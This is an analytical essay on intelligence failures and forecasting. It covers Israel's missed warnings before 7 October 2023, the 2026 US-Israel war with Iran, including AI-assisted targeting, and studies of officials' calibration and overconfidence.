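The commission objected that a single body had supplied every estimate the government saw. In 1974, after the inquiry, military intelligence created a Department of Control to check and contradict its other branches' assessments, according to Al Majalla. Israelis often call it the devil's advocate unit, or *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite turned out to be true."

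The unit was supposed to protect leaders from a shared assumption that no one questioned. For half a century, instructors also taught young analysts about 1973 as a warning. Milshtein (2026) recalls in *50 years and one day* that, shortly before Hamas attacked, speakers at the war's fiftieth anniversary assured Israelis that intelligence officers now thought differently.

### What Israel knew of Hamas's plan

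Hamas began discussing a large-scale attack after its 2014 war with Israel, according to an Israeli army report described by DW. Israeli intelligence obtained the resulting plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", in stages. The table shows these stages, based on Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'* and, for the earliest reports, Al-Araby Al-Jadeed (2026).

| Date | What Israel learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
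| 2016–2017 | Reports of a plan to break through the defences of the Gaza Division, the force guarding the border | No significant change in preparations |
| 2018 | An early, conceptual version of the plan | Planners received instructions to study the threat; Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly heard of it |
| May 2022 | A detailed operational version | Two discussions in the Operations Directorate that year; no reinforcements |
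| November 2022 | Nothing new | A Southern Command document of roughly 60 pages gave one page to a large above-ground "raid" |
| September 2023 | Renewed warnings from junior intelligence staff | Review teams largely endorsed the existing view of Hamas |

The detailed version ran to 40 pages. It included an opening rocket barrage, drones to knock out border cameras and automated weapons, and gunmen crossing by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot, according to a New York Times report cited in The Conversation's *How new reports reveal Israeli intelligence underestimated Hamas and other key weaknesses*. Hamas did all of this on 7 October. Weeks before the attack, Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence service, had also collected details of Hamas training to invade and take up to 250 hostages, according to Lawfare.

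Much of this information never reached the people who needed it. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, says he first heard of Jericho Wall towards the end of October 2023. Nobody briefed the head of the Operations Division on it either, according to Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas' Oct. 7 plan*. Some senior officers who read the 2022 version were not told that its core dated from 2018. They therefore didn't know that Hamas had spent years developing the same idea, which may have been the most alarming fact about the plan.

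Most of this evidence comes from the army's investigations of itself, so the record is least complete on what political leaders knew. A panel under the retired general Roni Numa is examining how officers handled the plan, but it has no mandate to investigate politicians. In October 2026 Srugim, an Israeli news site, quoted a former army investigator who complained that the panel had published nothing in the ten months since its appointment. Karmel's *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures* reports that the following month Israel's parliament voted 65 to 50 in a preliminary reading for an independent state commission of inquiry, which Netanyahu had refused to establish.

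### Why officers dismissed it

Israeli officers doubted that Hamas could carry out the Jericho Wall plan or wanted to. Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it was a framework for building up forces. The most extreme scenario that Southern Command prepared for involved several dozen attackers at six to eight points. On 7 October, about 5,500 people crossed at 114 breaches, according to the army's findings in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. The General Staff considered Hamas's roughly 15,000 rockets the main danger and assigned most of its intelligence resources to them.

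The belief that Hamas was deterred persisted under three chiefs of staff, according to preliminary findings of Numa's panel reported by Al-Araby Al-Jadeed. Halevi said in November 2026 that the army, the political leadership and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, had all thought Hamas did not want a major war. They ranked Hamas behind Iran and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, as JNS's *Oct. 7 was 'preventable failure,' but there was 'absolutely no betrayal'* reports.

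There was some logic to this, since armed groups write plans that they never use, and a captured plan doesn't show whether its owner has decided to act. Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who developed Jericho Wall, reportedly opposed carrying it out because he thought Israel's response would devastate Gaza and destroy Hamas. Israeli analysts expected Hamas to reason this way. But Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, and Mohammed Deif, its military commander, disagreed with Saad and removed him from his post. Israel had obtained the plan, but whether its prediction was right depended on which of these men prevailed.

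Even if Hamas seemed unlikely to attack, such thin defences weren't justified. A few more companies on the border would have cost far less than the national mobilisation that Israel's leaders hesitated over in 1973. Ynetnews's sources believe Southern Command might have asked for the extra companies if its commanders had known how old the plan was.

Only two or three junior non-commissioned officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One of them, known as "V.", served in Unit 8200. A superior dismissed the warnings as an "imaginary scenario". In October 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, gave V. a certificate and praised the officer's "intellectual courage", according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026).

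### Sensors, intercepts and the last night

The army's own inquiry listed overreliance on technological surveillance among its findings in February 2025, according to the Center for Israel Education. Ynetnews reports that a later review by the retired general Sami Turgeman found that intelligence collection in Gaza followed a narrow model that prevented effective alerts. Numa said in a recording broadcast in July 2026 that serious people in some units had believed they could replace Arabic-speaking listeners with speech-to-text software. A transcript can lose the tone and cultural context that an experienced listener would notice. However, Numa was describing an attitude and did not cite a particular conversation that the software had missed.

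The technology did pick up signs of the attack. At least five of these signs reached military intelligence and Southern Command during the night of 6 October, according to Ynetnews' *October 7*. Dozens of Israeli SIM cards became active in Gaza, Hamas's rocket units moved unusually, its anti-tank forces changed their deployment, senior figures behaved suspiciously, and Deif entered an underground emergency shelter. Officials considered the signs separately and found a harmless explanation for each.

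Suppose the chance of an invasion on any given night is 1 in 1,000, and each warning sign is three times as likely before an invasion as on other nights. One sign raises the chance to only 0.3 per cent, but five independent signs raise it to about 20 per cent. The chance would be lower than 20 per cent if the signs also tend to appear together during exercises, and officials had previously interpreted similar activity as exercises.

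The SIM cards were one example. According to *The signs were there* (Ilnai, 2024), Israeli agencies had seen such activations more than once, including at Passover in 2022, and had assumed they were drills because no attack followed. Material gathered during the war indicates that Hamas nearly carried out Jericho Wall around the spring holidays of 2022 and 2023. If the Passover activation was part of the preparations for that attack, Israeli analysts had treated a near-attack as evidence that such signals were harmless.

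Like Egypt in 1973, Hamas kept its plan secret from its own men. Most of the attackers followed their usual routine until they received the order at about 4 a.m., during prayers, according to Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024). An intelligence colonel told his commander that night that the other side was more alert than usual, but that he did not understand why. He could not have learned the reason by intercepting more communications between ordinary fighters, because they had not been told of the attack.

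### Did the devil's advocate unit fail?

The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit did what the unit's founders intended, warning four times in the three weeks before the October 2023 attack that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 report cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. The head sent two of the warnings in writing to all senior decision makers in the army and the government. By then the unit had only a handful of staff, and senior officials ignored both written warnings, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later*.

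Part of the difficulty is that when a unit has to contradict every assessment, its disagreement alone is no evidence that an assessment is wrong, so readers have to rely on its arguments. A warning of a "confrontation" could also have been read as meaning another round of rocket fire, which the army already expected. V.'s objection should have carried more weight because nobody had assigned V. to object and the objection concerned a specific plan.

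In September 2023 Southern Command set up "red teams" to test the belief that Hamas was deterred. At the end of the month they reported that Sinwar was acting pragmatically and did not want escalation. Unlike the devil's advocate unit, these teams were free to agree with the assessment, and they largely did. Leaders who received both views could easily treat the teams' agreement as independent confirmation and the unit's dissent as routine.

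Bar-Joseph told Milshtein that many people within military intelligence warned of war in 1973 and Zeira ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong along with its chief. Too little dissent was therefore never the main problem in 1973, and a unit created to supply more of it could not make commanders act. The unit may have prevented smaller mistakes between the two wars without the public learning of it. But it may also have led Israelis to believe they had already learned the lesson of 1973, and so to trust the estimates it was supposed to challenge even more.

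The Agranat Commission had also found that Israel's defence worked only if a warning arrived, a weakness that an office writing dissenting papers cannot fix. Zamir said in October 2026 that the army was now building its strategy around readiness for a surprise war, and that it had to grow to do so. Such a defence depends less on predicting an attack correctly, but Israel will have to pay for the extra soldiers every year, whether or not an attack comes.

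## What did the United States and Israel misjudge about Iran in 2026?

In 2026 the United States and Israel pressed Iran too hard, the opposite of Israel's mistake in 1973 and 2023, when it prepared too little for attacks. They began a war on 28 February with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, whom their intelligence services had located precisely. His government survived, attacked American allies across the Gulf, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. The strait had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Nine months later the two sides still had no settlement.

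### The demands of February

Protests over the economy broke out across Iran in late December 2025, and the government crushed them in January. Human rights groups counted at least 7,000 dead, according to RFE/RL's *Witkoff Says Trump 'Curious' Why Iran Hasn't 'Capitulated'*. President Trump vowed to retaliate and ordered a large military build-up in the region, Good Morning America (2026) reported. But his demands were mostly about weapons. The United States wanted Iran to give up its enriched uranium, stop supporting militants in the Middle East and accept limits on its missiles, according to *Iran* (Oelofse and Ford, 2026). On 19 February Trump gave Iran 10 to 15 days to make a deal or face "really bad things".

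In an interview recorded the same day, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff said the president was "curious" why Iran had not "capitulated" when the United States had sent so much naval power. Trump had some reason to expect Iran to give way. US forces had bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, so its leaders knew how much damage a war could do. In a post on 11 February quoted by RFE/RL, Trump recalled those strikes and said he hoped Iran would be "more reasonable" this time.

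But a target may also think that giving in is dangerous. Trump had withdrawn from an earlier nuclear agreement in 2018, so Iran's leaders had reason to doubt that a new one would last. Giving up their missiles and allied militias would also have made the next demand harder to resist. Suppose they thought they had a 70 per cent chance of keeping power if they fought, but only a 60 per cent chance if they disarmed and then faced new pressure from abroad and protests at home. They would refuse, and sending more warships would change their minds only if it reduced their chance of keeping power in a war below 60 per cent.

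Iran offered to accept some limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, promised a written proposal within days. Nobody can know whether a smaller American demand would have produced an agreement, or whether Trump had already decided to attack. But Witkoff's remark suggests that Trump had expected the build-up to work.

Araghchi also said on 22 February that Iran could not reach the American mainland, so it would strike US bases in the Middle East. He meant the threat, but he could have made it just as easily if he were bluffing, so by Fearon's reasoning Washington could learn little from it. Berlin discounted Russia's warnings in July 1914 in much the same way.

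### Retaliation and stalemate

Ewers and Tabatabai report in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* that Iran launched missiles or drones at all six Arab Gulf states on the first day of the war. It then closed the Strait of Hormuz without a naval blockade. According to the international security scholar Toft in *Overconfidence is how today's wars are lost*, a few strikes by cheap drones were enough to convince insurers and shipping companies that the passage was unsafe, and tanker traffic fell almost to zero. On 8 March, Iran's leading clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who is thought to be even more hardline, to succeed him.

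Pakistan brokered a ceasefire on 7 April. In the talks that followed, Iran refused the American demands on its nuclear programme, and Trump imposed a blockade of his own. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he expected the blockade to make Iran accept his terms quickly, but it did not. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but it soon collapsed in a dispute over the strait, and talks in September did not narrow their differences (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026).

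On 4 December Iran's top security official said that the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, with "no exceptions", according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. The US blockade had redirected 163 ships. The White House maintained that the strait was open and safe, but shipping analysts at Kpler had counted at least 19 attacks on vessels in or near it between 1 and 27 November, and oil still cost over 30 per cent more than before the war. Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government.

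Trump was still puzzled by Iran's refusals. "Are they crazy? Maybe they are," he said on 26 November, according to Israel National News' *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens*. Leaders who decide that their opponents are irrational can avoid asking whether they misjudged what those opponents would concede. Iranian officials were just as confident. A spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, predicted that the cost of the blockade would force the Americans to leave. Toft cites the historian Geoffrey Blainey's argument that wars end when fighting leads both sides to agree on their relative power. Early in the war, she thought this was already happening, but by December each side still expected the other to give way.

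### Finding Khamenei and predicting a revolt

The attack on Khamenei depended on excellent intelligence. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, credits the United States and Israel with years of "intelligence dominance" over Iran. The CIA had reportedly located Khamenei with "high fidelity" in the days before the strike. The strike also caught Iran by surprise in the middle of negotiations. Just Security's *How Good is Our Intelligence on Iran?* cites reports that an American agent in Iran described Khamenei's daily routine and that the Mossad hacked Tehran's traffic cameras.

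The same article suggests that this success may have hidden a gap in what the two countries knew about Iran's plans, because both seemed unprepared for its response. It recommends recruiting agents close to Iran's leaders. Such agents might have warned of the attacks on the Gulf states, but they could not have reported whether ordinary Iranians would revolt, since millions of people had yet to decide. Many who disliked the government had watched it kill thousands of protesters a few weeks earlier.

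On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented Trump with a four-part plan, from killing Khamenei to installing a secular government. US intelligence judged the first two goals feasible but considered an uprising and a change of government unrealistic, according to Particle's *How Netanyahu’s Pitch Led Trump to War With Iran*. That article is an automated summary of a New York Times report, so it is a weak source for the details.

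A plan with several steps is less likely to succeed than its least likely step. In an invented example, the attackers have a 95 per cent chance of killing the enemy leader. If that works, they have an 80 per cent chance of crippling his forces, then a 20 per cent chance of setting off a successful revolt, and then a 50 per cent chance of getting a friendlier government. The whole plan has about an 8 per cent chance of success. If perfect intelligence made both military steps certain, that would rise only to 10 per cent. An attacking government's leader, impressed by accurate targeting, could easily expect much better odds.

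### What did the Mossad forecast?

Mossad head David Barnea was the main advocate of the plan for regime change, but accounts of what he predicted differ. The New York Times published the best-known version, reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Israel’s Mossad thought it could ignite rebellion inside Iran. That hasn’t happened* (2026). The Jerusalem Post disputed it two days later. Barnea defended himself in a speech covered by Ynetnews' *Mossad chief*. *Kurds, Ahmadinejad and a march on Tehran* (Eyal, 2026) describes the Mossad's presentation to Israeli ministers on the eve of the war.

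| Made public | Forecast attributed to Barnea or the Mossad | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | The Mossad could probably set off riots within days, which could even bring down the government | More than a dozen current and former officials, most of them unnamed |
| 24 March | Regime change would most likely take a year | Unnamed sources |
| April | The task would continue after the fighting | Barnea himself, after the ceasefire |
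| 3 August | Regime change would take "one to three years" | An account of the presentation, with an unnamed minister's recollection |

These versions conflict less than the headlines suggest. In the New York Times account, "within days" refers to the start of unrest, and the government's fall might follow later. Barnea could have predicted early riots and also told ministers that regime change would take a year. The versions conflict more over the riots, because officials familiar with the matter told Ynetnews that he expected heavy bombing to keep people at home.

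All of these sources had reasons to protect someone. The Jerusalem Post suggested that people around Netanyahu or Trump, or in the Israeli army, were trying to shift the blame to Barnea. Barnea's denial came after the early uprising had failed to happen.

If the ministers heard "one to three years", some of them ignored it. One told Eyal they had understood the goal to be "rapid and sweeping regime change", with Khamenei dead, Kurdish fighters invading, protesters in the streets and former president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad working for Israel. They may have mistaken a cautious phrase for an endorsement, as Kennedy did when he was told the Bay of Pigs plan had a "fair chance".

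If the government had had an even chance of falling within a year, and the danger to it had been the same every day, it would have had only about a 7 per cent chance of falling in the 38 days before the April ceasefire. A minister who accepted Barnea's estimate should therefore have prepared for a government that could still retaliate throughout the bombing.

The early uprising did not happen. But a forecast that the government would fall within one to three years runs until February 2029, so the government's survival to December 2026 can't refute it. The allies also carried out only part of the plan. Trump vetoed Israeli support for a Kurdish invasion, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Inside Israel's scrapped plan to topple Iran's regime with Kurdish forces*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli plan to trigger Iranian uprising has failed to materialize* reports that he told Kurdish leaders to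 stand down on 7 March. The Israeli journalist Yossi Melman said that a strike meant to kill Ahmadinejad's guards wounded Ahmadinejad, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Yossi Melman on Israeli Intelligence*.

This is only a partial defence, because Turkey was bound to object to a Kurdish invasion, and a good forecast would have allowed for the chance that Trump would listen. Some of the plan's supporters have also stopped giving dates that could prove them wrong. The Times of Israel quoted a former Mossad official as telling an interviewer that he couldn't say whether the government would fall in six months or three years, but that there was "no doubt" it would.

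### What American analysts expected

In February the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, concluded that neither limited strikes nor a long campaign was likely to bring a new government to power, even if the attackers killed Iran's leaders. It expected the Iranian establishment to try to preserve continuity and saw no united opposition ready to take over. *U.S. intel assessment* (Price and Jalonick, 2026) relies on two unnamed people who described the classified report. Officials who leak an old assessment may choose one that makes them look wise, but the article appeared on 9 March, when some officials still thought a quick collapse was possible.

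Trump's senior advisers were also sceptical. On 12 February the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, called Israeli ideas about regime change "farcical", and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, agreed in coarser language, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Times of Israel's *'Trump’s hawkish thinking aligned with Netanyahu’s'*. Analysts in Israeli military intelligence doubted the plan too.

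Iran's government survived, but this alone is only modest evidence for the council's forecast. If one agency puts the chance of regime change at 10 per cent and another puts it at 60, survival is 90 per cent likely on the first estimate and 40 per cent likely on the second, so it favours the first by only a little more than two to one. The case for the council is stronger because it also correctly predicted how the establishment would respond to Khamenei's death.

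American experts were right that Iran's government would survive, but they misjudged how it would fight. Ewers and Tabatabai write that experts had expected Iran to spare the Gulf states it considered uninvolved, such as Oman. They had foreseen that Iran might close the strait, but only as a last resort, because closing it would stop Iran's own exports. Instead, Iran closed it to its adversaries and kept sending its own cargo through. Experts had also overestimated how much Iran's allied militias would do. Hezbollah fought on a smaller scale than many had predicted, and the Houthis in Yemen waited a month before firing.

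### Why the warnings did not stop the war

Toft attributes the misjudgment to overconfidence "bred by recent success". In January 2026 US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, quickly and with little loss. Before the 2026 war with Iran, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, dismissed fears about oil supplies because prices had barely moved during Israel's 12-day war in June 2025. But Iran had left the Strait of Hormuz open in that war. Its leaders had much less to lose by closing it once the United States and Israel were trying to overthrow them.

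Toft's "hubris/humility index" rises when leaders overestimate their own abilities, underestimate the adversary or dismiss uncertainty. The index therefore combines confidence in one's strength with confidence in one's knowledge. American confidence in the air campaign was largely justified, since the campaign destroyed most of Iran's navy and air force. The larger error was about what Iran would do afterwards.

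Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* blames the way Trump makes decisions. It describes a problem it calls "permission capture", in which sound intelligence may be available but the president prefers people who tell him that he can act. Those people may be foreign leaders, political loyalists or advisers who have learned that disagreeing hurts them. On this account, better intelligence would not have helped, because Trump chose Netanyahu's version, a quick victory, over the complications that American officials raised.

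RUSI similarly argues that intelligence guided the bombing but had little influence on policy. Its best evidence is the preparations the administration did not make, since preparations are a better guide to what leaders believed than their later statements. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said of the strait's closure, "We planned for it." RUSI replies that a government expecting wide retaliation would probably have moved more missile defences to the Gulf in advance, and that one expecting trouble in the strait might have attacked the Revolutionary Guards' small boats before Iran's larger warships.

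The political scientist Richard Betts argued more generally in 1978, as Just Security summarises it, that intelligence often fails when it passes from analysts to leaders, who decide which warnings matter. The Soviet Union in 1941 fits this argument well, because Stalin rejected largely accurate reports. The American estimate on Iraq in 2002 and the Israeli estimate in 1973 fit less well, because the analysts themselves were wrong. In 2026 the American analysts were mostly right about regime change, so Betts's argument fits the American decision better than it fits the 1973 and 2002 cases.

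Trump also had an Israeli forecast, so he could reject the American one without rejecting intelligence altogether. If Barnea was as optimistic as the New York Times reported, Trump and Netanyahu trusted a poor estimate over a better one. But if he was as cautious as Eyal's account suggests, both countries' services had warned against expecting a quick collapse, and the leaders' confidence did not come from them.

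It is also unclear how much Trump counted on regime change. Ynetnews' *How Trump decided to strike Iran* reports that he agreed with Netanyahu about the strikes but rejected the regime-change scenarios, whereas the earlier New York Times account says he shared Netanyahu's optimism. He may have thought that destroying Iran's missiles and navy was reason enough for war. Israeli leaders could also accept poor odds. According to Eyal, Netanyahu told Trump that doing nothing would be worse than trying and failing. Ze'ev Elkin, a member of Israel's security cabinet, said in an interview quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that every day spent weakening the Iranian government was a gain for Israel.

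Overconfidence therefore explains the decision to attack less well than it explains the thin preparations in the Gulf and Trump's repeated expectation that Iran was about to give in. That expectation is also the best-documented error. Witkoff described it on television in February and Trump expressed it publicly in November, so the evidence for it does not depend on leaks.

### Faster targeting

The US military used AI in this war on an unusual scale. Its central system, the Maven Smart System made by the American software company Palantir, combined hundreds of intelligence sources to find and rank targets. Claude, Anthropic's language model, provided a further layer of reasoning within the system, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral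 Brad Cooper, who commanded them, said AI had helped cut tasks from hours or days to seconds.

Choosing targets requires knowing where things are and which matter most to the enemy's forces, but not whether a government will surrender once they are gone. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The number of targets struck is easy to report every day, and it can rise quickly without the enemy becoming more willing to concede. By July, Cooper had told Washington that his list of targets was mostly exhausted, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios. Iran had still not accepted American terms.

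"Betrayed" is too strong a word, because O'Connor's article reports former officials' view that the systems largely did what their designers intended. The AI critic Gary Marcus made a different complaint in his April piece *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, arguing that AI was useful for operations but bad at strategy. He was elaborating on a diplomat's remark, and he presumed, without giving evidence, that the United States had used AI to plan its strategy. If officials did ask an AI system whether Iran would capitulate, they have not published the answer.

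Maven's speed also did not guarantee accurate information. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. News reports citing US officials have attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards, because an AI tool that copies existing practices can repeat their errors faster.

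## Are officials and analysts overconfident in general?

Historians study Iraq in 2003, the surprises of 1941, 1973 and 2023, and the Iran war because someone's expectations failed. Cases chosen this way can show how errors arise, but not how common they are. Suppose an intelligence service makes 100 estimates, each with 90 per cent confidence, and 90 turn out right. The service is perfectly calibrated, but a historian who studies only the ten wrong estimates may conclude that it is badly overconfident.

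Intelligence services have rarely supplied the cases needed to judge whether officials and analysts are overconfident in general. The CIA's Abbot Smith recalled in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that someone at every training course asked him what the estimates' score was, and that he usually gave a "vague and unconvincing" answer. Decades later, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reported that most intelligence organisations still did not track the accuracy of their forecasts.

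### The warning of 2022

The American warning before Russia's invasion of Ukraine was confident and proved right. From late 2021, US officials said that Russia was preparing to attack. On 18 February 2022 President Biden said he was convinced that President Putin had decided to attack, and Russia invaded six days later. Several European governments had doubted the warning, and Ukraine's president had played down the danger in public.

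Many of the same American officials were wrong about what would happen next. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Instead, Russian forces withdrew from the area around the city after about five weeks. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Scott Berrier, told senators that he had been wrong to question the Ukrainians' will to fight.

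Satellites could photograph the preparations Russia had already made, but many of the Ukrainians who would do the fighting had not yet decided how hard they would resist. Officials also overrated the Russian army, which had existed for years, so their error wasn't only about the future. These judgements are too few to show how well calibrated officials are.

### A survey of 1,894 officials

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners. The participants took his surveys between 2015 and 2023 while studying at four institutions, including the NATO Defense College and the US National War College. In most classes, more than 90 per cent of students took part.

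Each official was given 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each one was true. Most were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Fewer were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

The officials were far too sure of themselves. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only 57 per cent of the time. Even when they answered 0 or 100 per cent, claiming certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All 19 groups that took the survey were overconfident, and soldiers did no better or worse than civilians. The table compares the officials with two groups of non-officials.

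| Stated chance that a statement was true | How often it was true: officials | Good Judgment Project | Online respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The online respondents took the same survey as one class at the National War College, and comparing the two groups suggests that a career in national security gave the officials little advantage in calibration. Participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting competition that recruited thousands of volunteers, did better, but their results are harder to interpret because they answered different questions.

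Friedman also calculated each official's *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better, and answering "50 per cent" to every question scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68 per cent of them would have scored better by answering "50 per cent" every time.

The statements that officials considered more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their excessive certainty cancelled out the benefit. An official who says "90 per cent" about statements that are true 57 per cent of the time will score about 0.35. Saying "57 per cent" would improve the score to about 0.245. In the survey, 96 per cent of officials would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

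Some officials answered in standard intelligence phrases instead of numbers, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time, so unfamiliarity with numbers doesn't explain the overconfidence. Overconfidence was even greater on the forecasts than on questions of fact, but that may be because the forecasts were harder.

### The way a question is put

Officials were more likely to believe a false statement than to reject a true one. Statements they rated 90 per cent likely to be true were true 57 per cent of the time, an error of 33 percentage points. The error was smaller, at 22 points, for statements they rated 10 per cent likely to be true, which were true 32 per cent of the time.

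Friedman's wording of the survey could have produced this result, so he tested it with pairs of opposite questions. Half of a group might estimate the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, while the other half estimated the chance that Islamic State had killed more. The two averages should add up to about 100 per cent. Across 280 pairs, the mean total was 110 per cent, and 244 pairs totalled more than 100.

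Whichever statement the officials read therefore gained about five points. A leader who asks "Will the target give way?" may hear a more encouraging answer than one who asks "Will the target refuse?", and five points could be enough to push the estimate past a threshold like the 60 per cent in the earlier bargaining example. Friedman suggests that this tendency may contribute to exaggerated threats and to wars in which both sides expect to win. It can also make officials less alarmed. If asked in September 2023 whether Hamas was deterred, an Israeli officer with this tendency would have been too ready to agree. Friedman's remedy is to estimate the chances of several competing explanations together. For Iraq's aluminium tubes, this would have meant dividing 100 per cent between centrifuges, rockets and any other use.

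### Two minutes of training

Overconfidence on the survey was fairly easy to reduce. Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read an explanation before they began, which took them two minutes on average, while 643 others started without it. In the explanation, he described how overconfident earlier participants had been and told the officials that almost all of those participants would have scored better by expressing less certainty.

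The officials who read the training material had a better average Brier score (0.274) than the others (0.291). Their typical answer became more cautious, moving from about 78 per cent (or 22, for statements they doubted) to about 73 (or 27), which accounts for almost all of the improvement. Their average was still worse than 0.25, the score for answering "50 per cent" every time, but the training closed about two-fifths of the gap.

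It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, because each official took the survey only once, immediately after reading the explanation. They may have learned to judge uncertainty better, or may just have followed a hint to give less extreme answers. Standard *calibration training* takes longer. Participants make judgements, see how accurate they were, and try again. Friedman cites an experiment in which a course of six videos made intelligence analysts more accurate, and another in which an hour of online training helped volunteers in the Good Judgment Project.

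### Forecasts in real intelligence reports

The officials gave quick answers to survey questions, with little at stake. An analyst writing a report for the government has more time and more to lose, and may do much better. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts written between 2005 and 2011 by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts gave numerical probabilities for their forecasts in internal versions of their reports, and two experts from outside the analysts' division later determined what had happened.

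In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent, and their average Brier score was 0.074. The analysts were *under*confident, because events they thought likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. They were most cautious about difficult questions and about those that mattered most to policymakers.

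Mandel and Barnes looked for a formula to correct the forecasts after the fact. If *f* is the original probability, the corrected probability is *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ), and values of *a* above 1 move forecasts further from 50 per cent. The best value was 2.2, which turns a forecast of 75 per cent into about 92 per cent and a forecast of 10 per cent into just under 1 per cent. This correction reduced the typical gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened from about 13 percentage points to 4.

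Underconfidence also leads to bad decisions. A government using the earlier 5 per cent threshold for calling up reserves will mobilise unnecessarily if its analysts put the chance at 10 per cent when it is really 1 per cent.

These results may overstate the analysts' accuracy. Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the forecasts were worded too vaguely to tell whether they had come true. About 16 per cent of the forecasts they might otherwise have used had no number, but counting those as "50 per cent" would raise the average Brier score only to 0.097. The analysts also chose what to forecast, and could have chosen easy subjects. In one published example, they judged that two countries were very unlikely to launch an offensive war in the next six months, which is usually a safe prediction.

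Mandel and Barnes (2018), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested this objection with a larger collection of 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which they could score. The scored forecasts were again well calibrated but underconfident. Those presented as key judgements in the reports were as good as the rest, which is evidence that easy subjects don't explain the results.

A forecaster can have a good average score and still fail to warn of the one event that matters. Suppose an agency says every week for 100 weeks that the chance of an attack is 1 per cent, and the rival attacks once. The agency is perfectly calibrated and has an excellent Brier score of about 0.01, yet it gave no useful warning. Israel's forecasting record before October 1973 or October 2023 could have looked similarly good to someone who compared it only with how often war broke out.

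Two studies of American intelligence, both summarised by Friedman, were less favourable. In one, Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgements in National Intelligence Estimates about whether other countries would seek nuclear weapons. The analysts were quite overconfident in the late 1950s but became much more accurate in the 1960s, and Miller concludes that they learned from their early failures. They had an unusually good chance to learn because they kept returning to the same question about many of the same countries.

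Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts by US analysts and found them overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall. But they had to turn statements in finished reports into precise questions and estimate the probabilities the reports implied. Some of the apparent miscalibration could therefore come from how people interpreted the reports rather than from what the analysts believed.

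### Intuition and reviewed analysis

Friedman recommends the opposite correction to Mandel and Barnes. He advises officials to treat a likely outcome as closer to 60 per cent than to 90, and to discount other people's advice in the same way. A leader who did this to the Canadian reports would make their forecasts less accurate. If events forecast at 75 per cent happen 92 per cent of the time, lowering the forecast to 60 worsens its average Brier score from about 0.10 to 0.18.

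Several differences might explain why Canadian analysts are cautious when officials in a classroom are not. The analysts wrote about regions they specialised in, while the officials had to answer whatever the survey asked. Managers reviewed every Canadian forecast, often after other experts had commented, and could change it. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were also careful because they had to defend their judgements to sceptical readers. The commentary *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) suggests the same reason for their extra caution on important questions.

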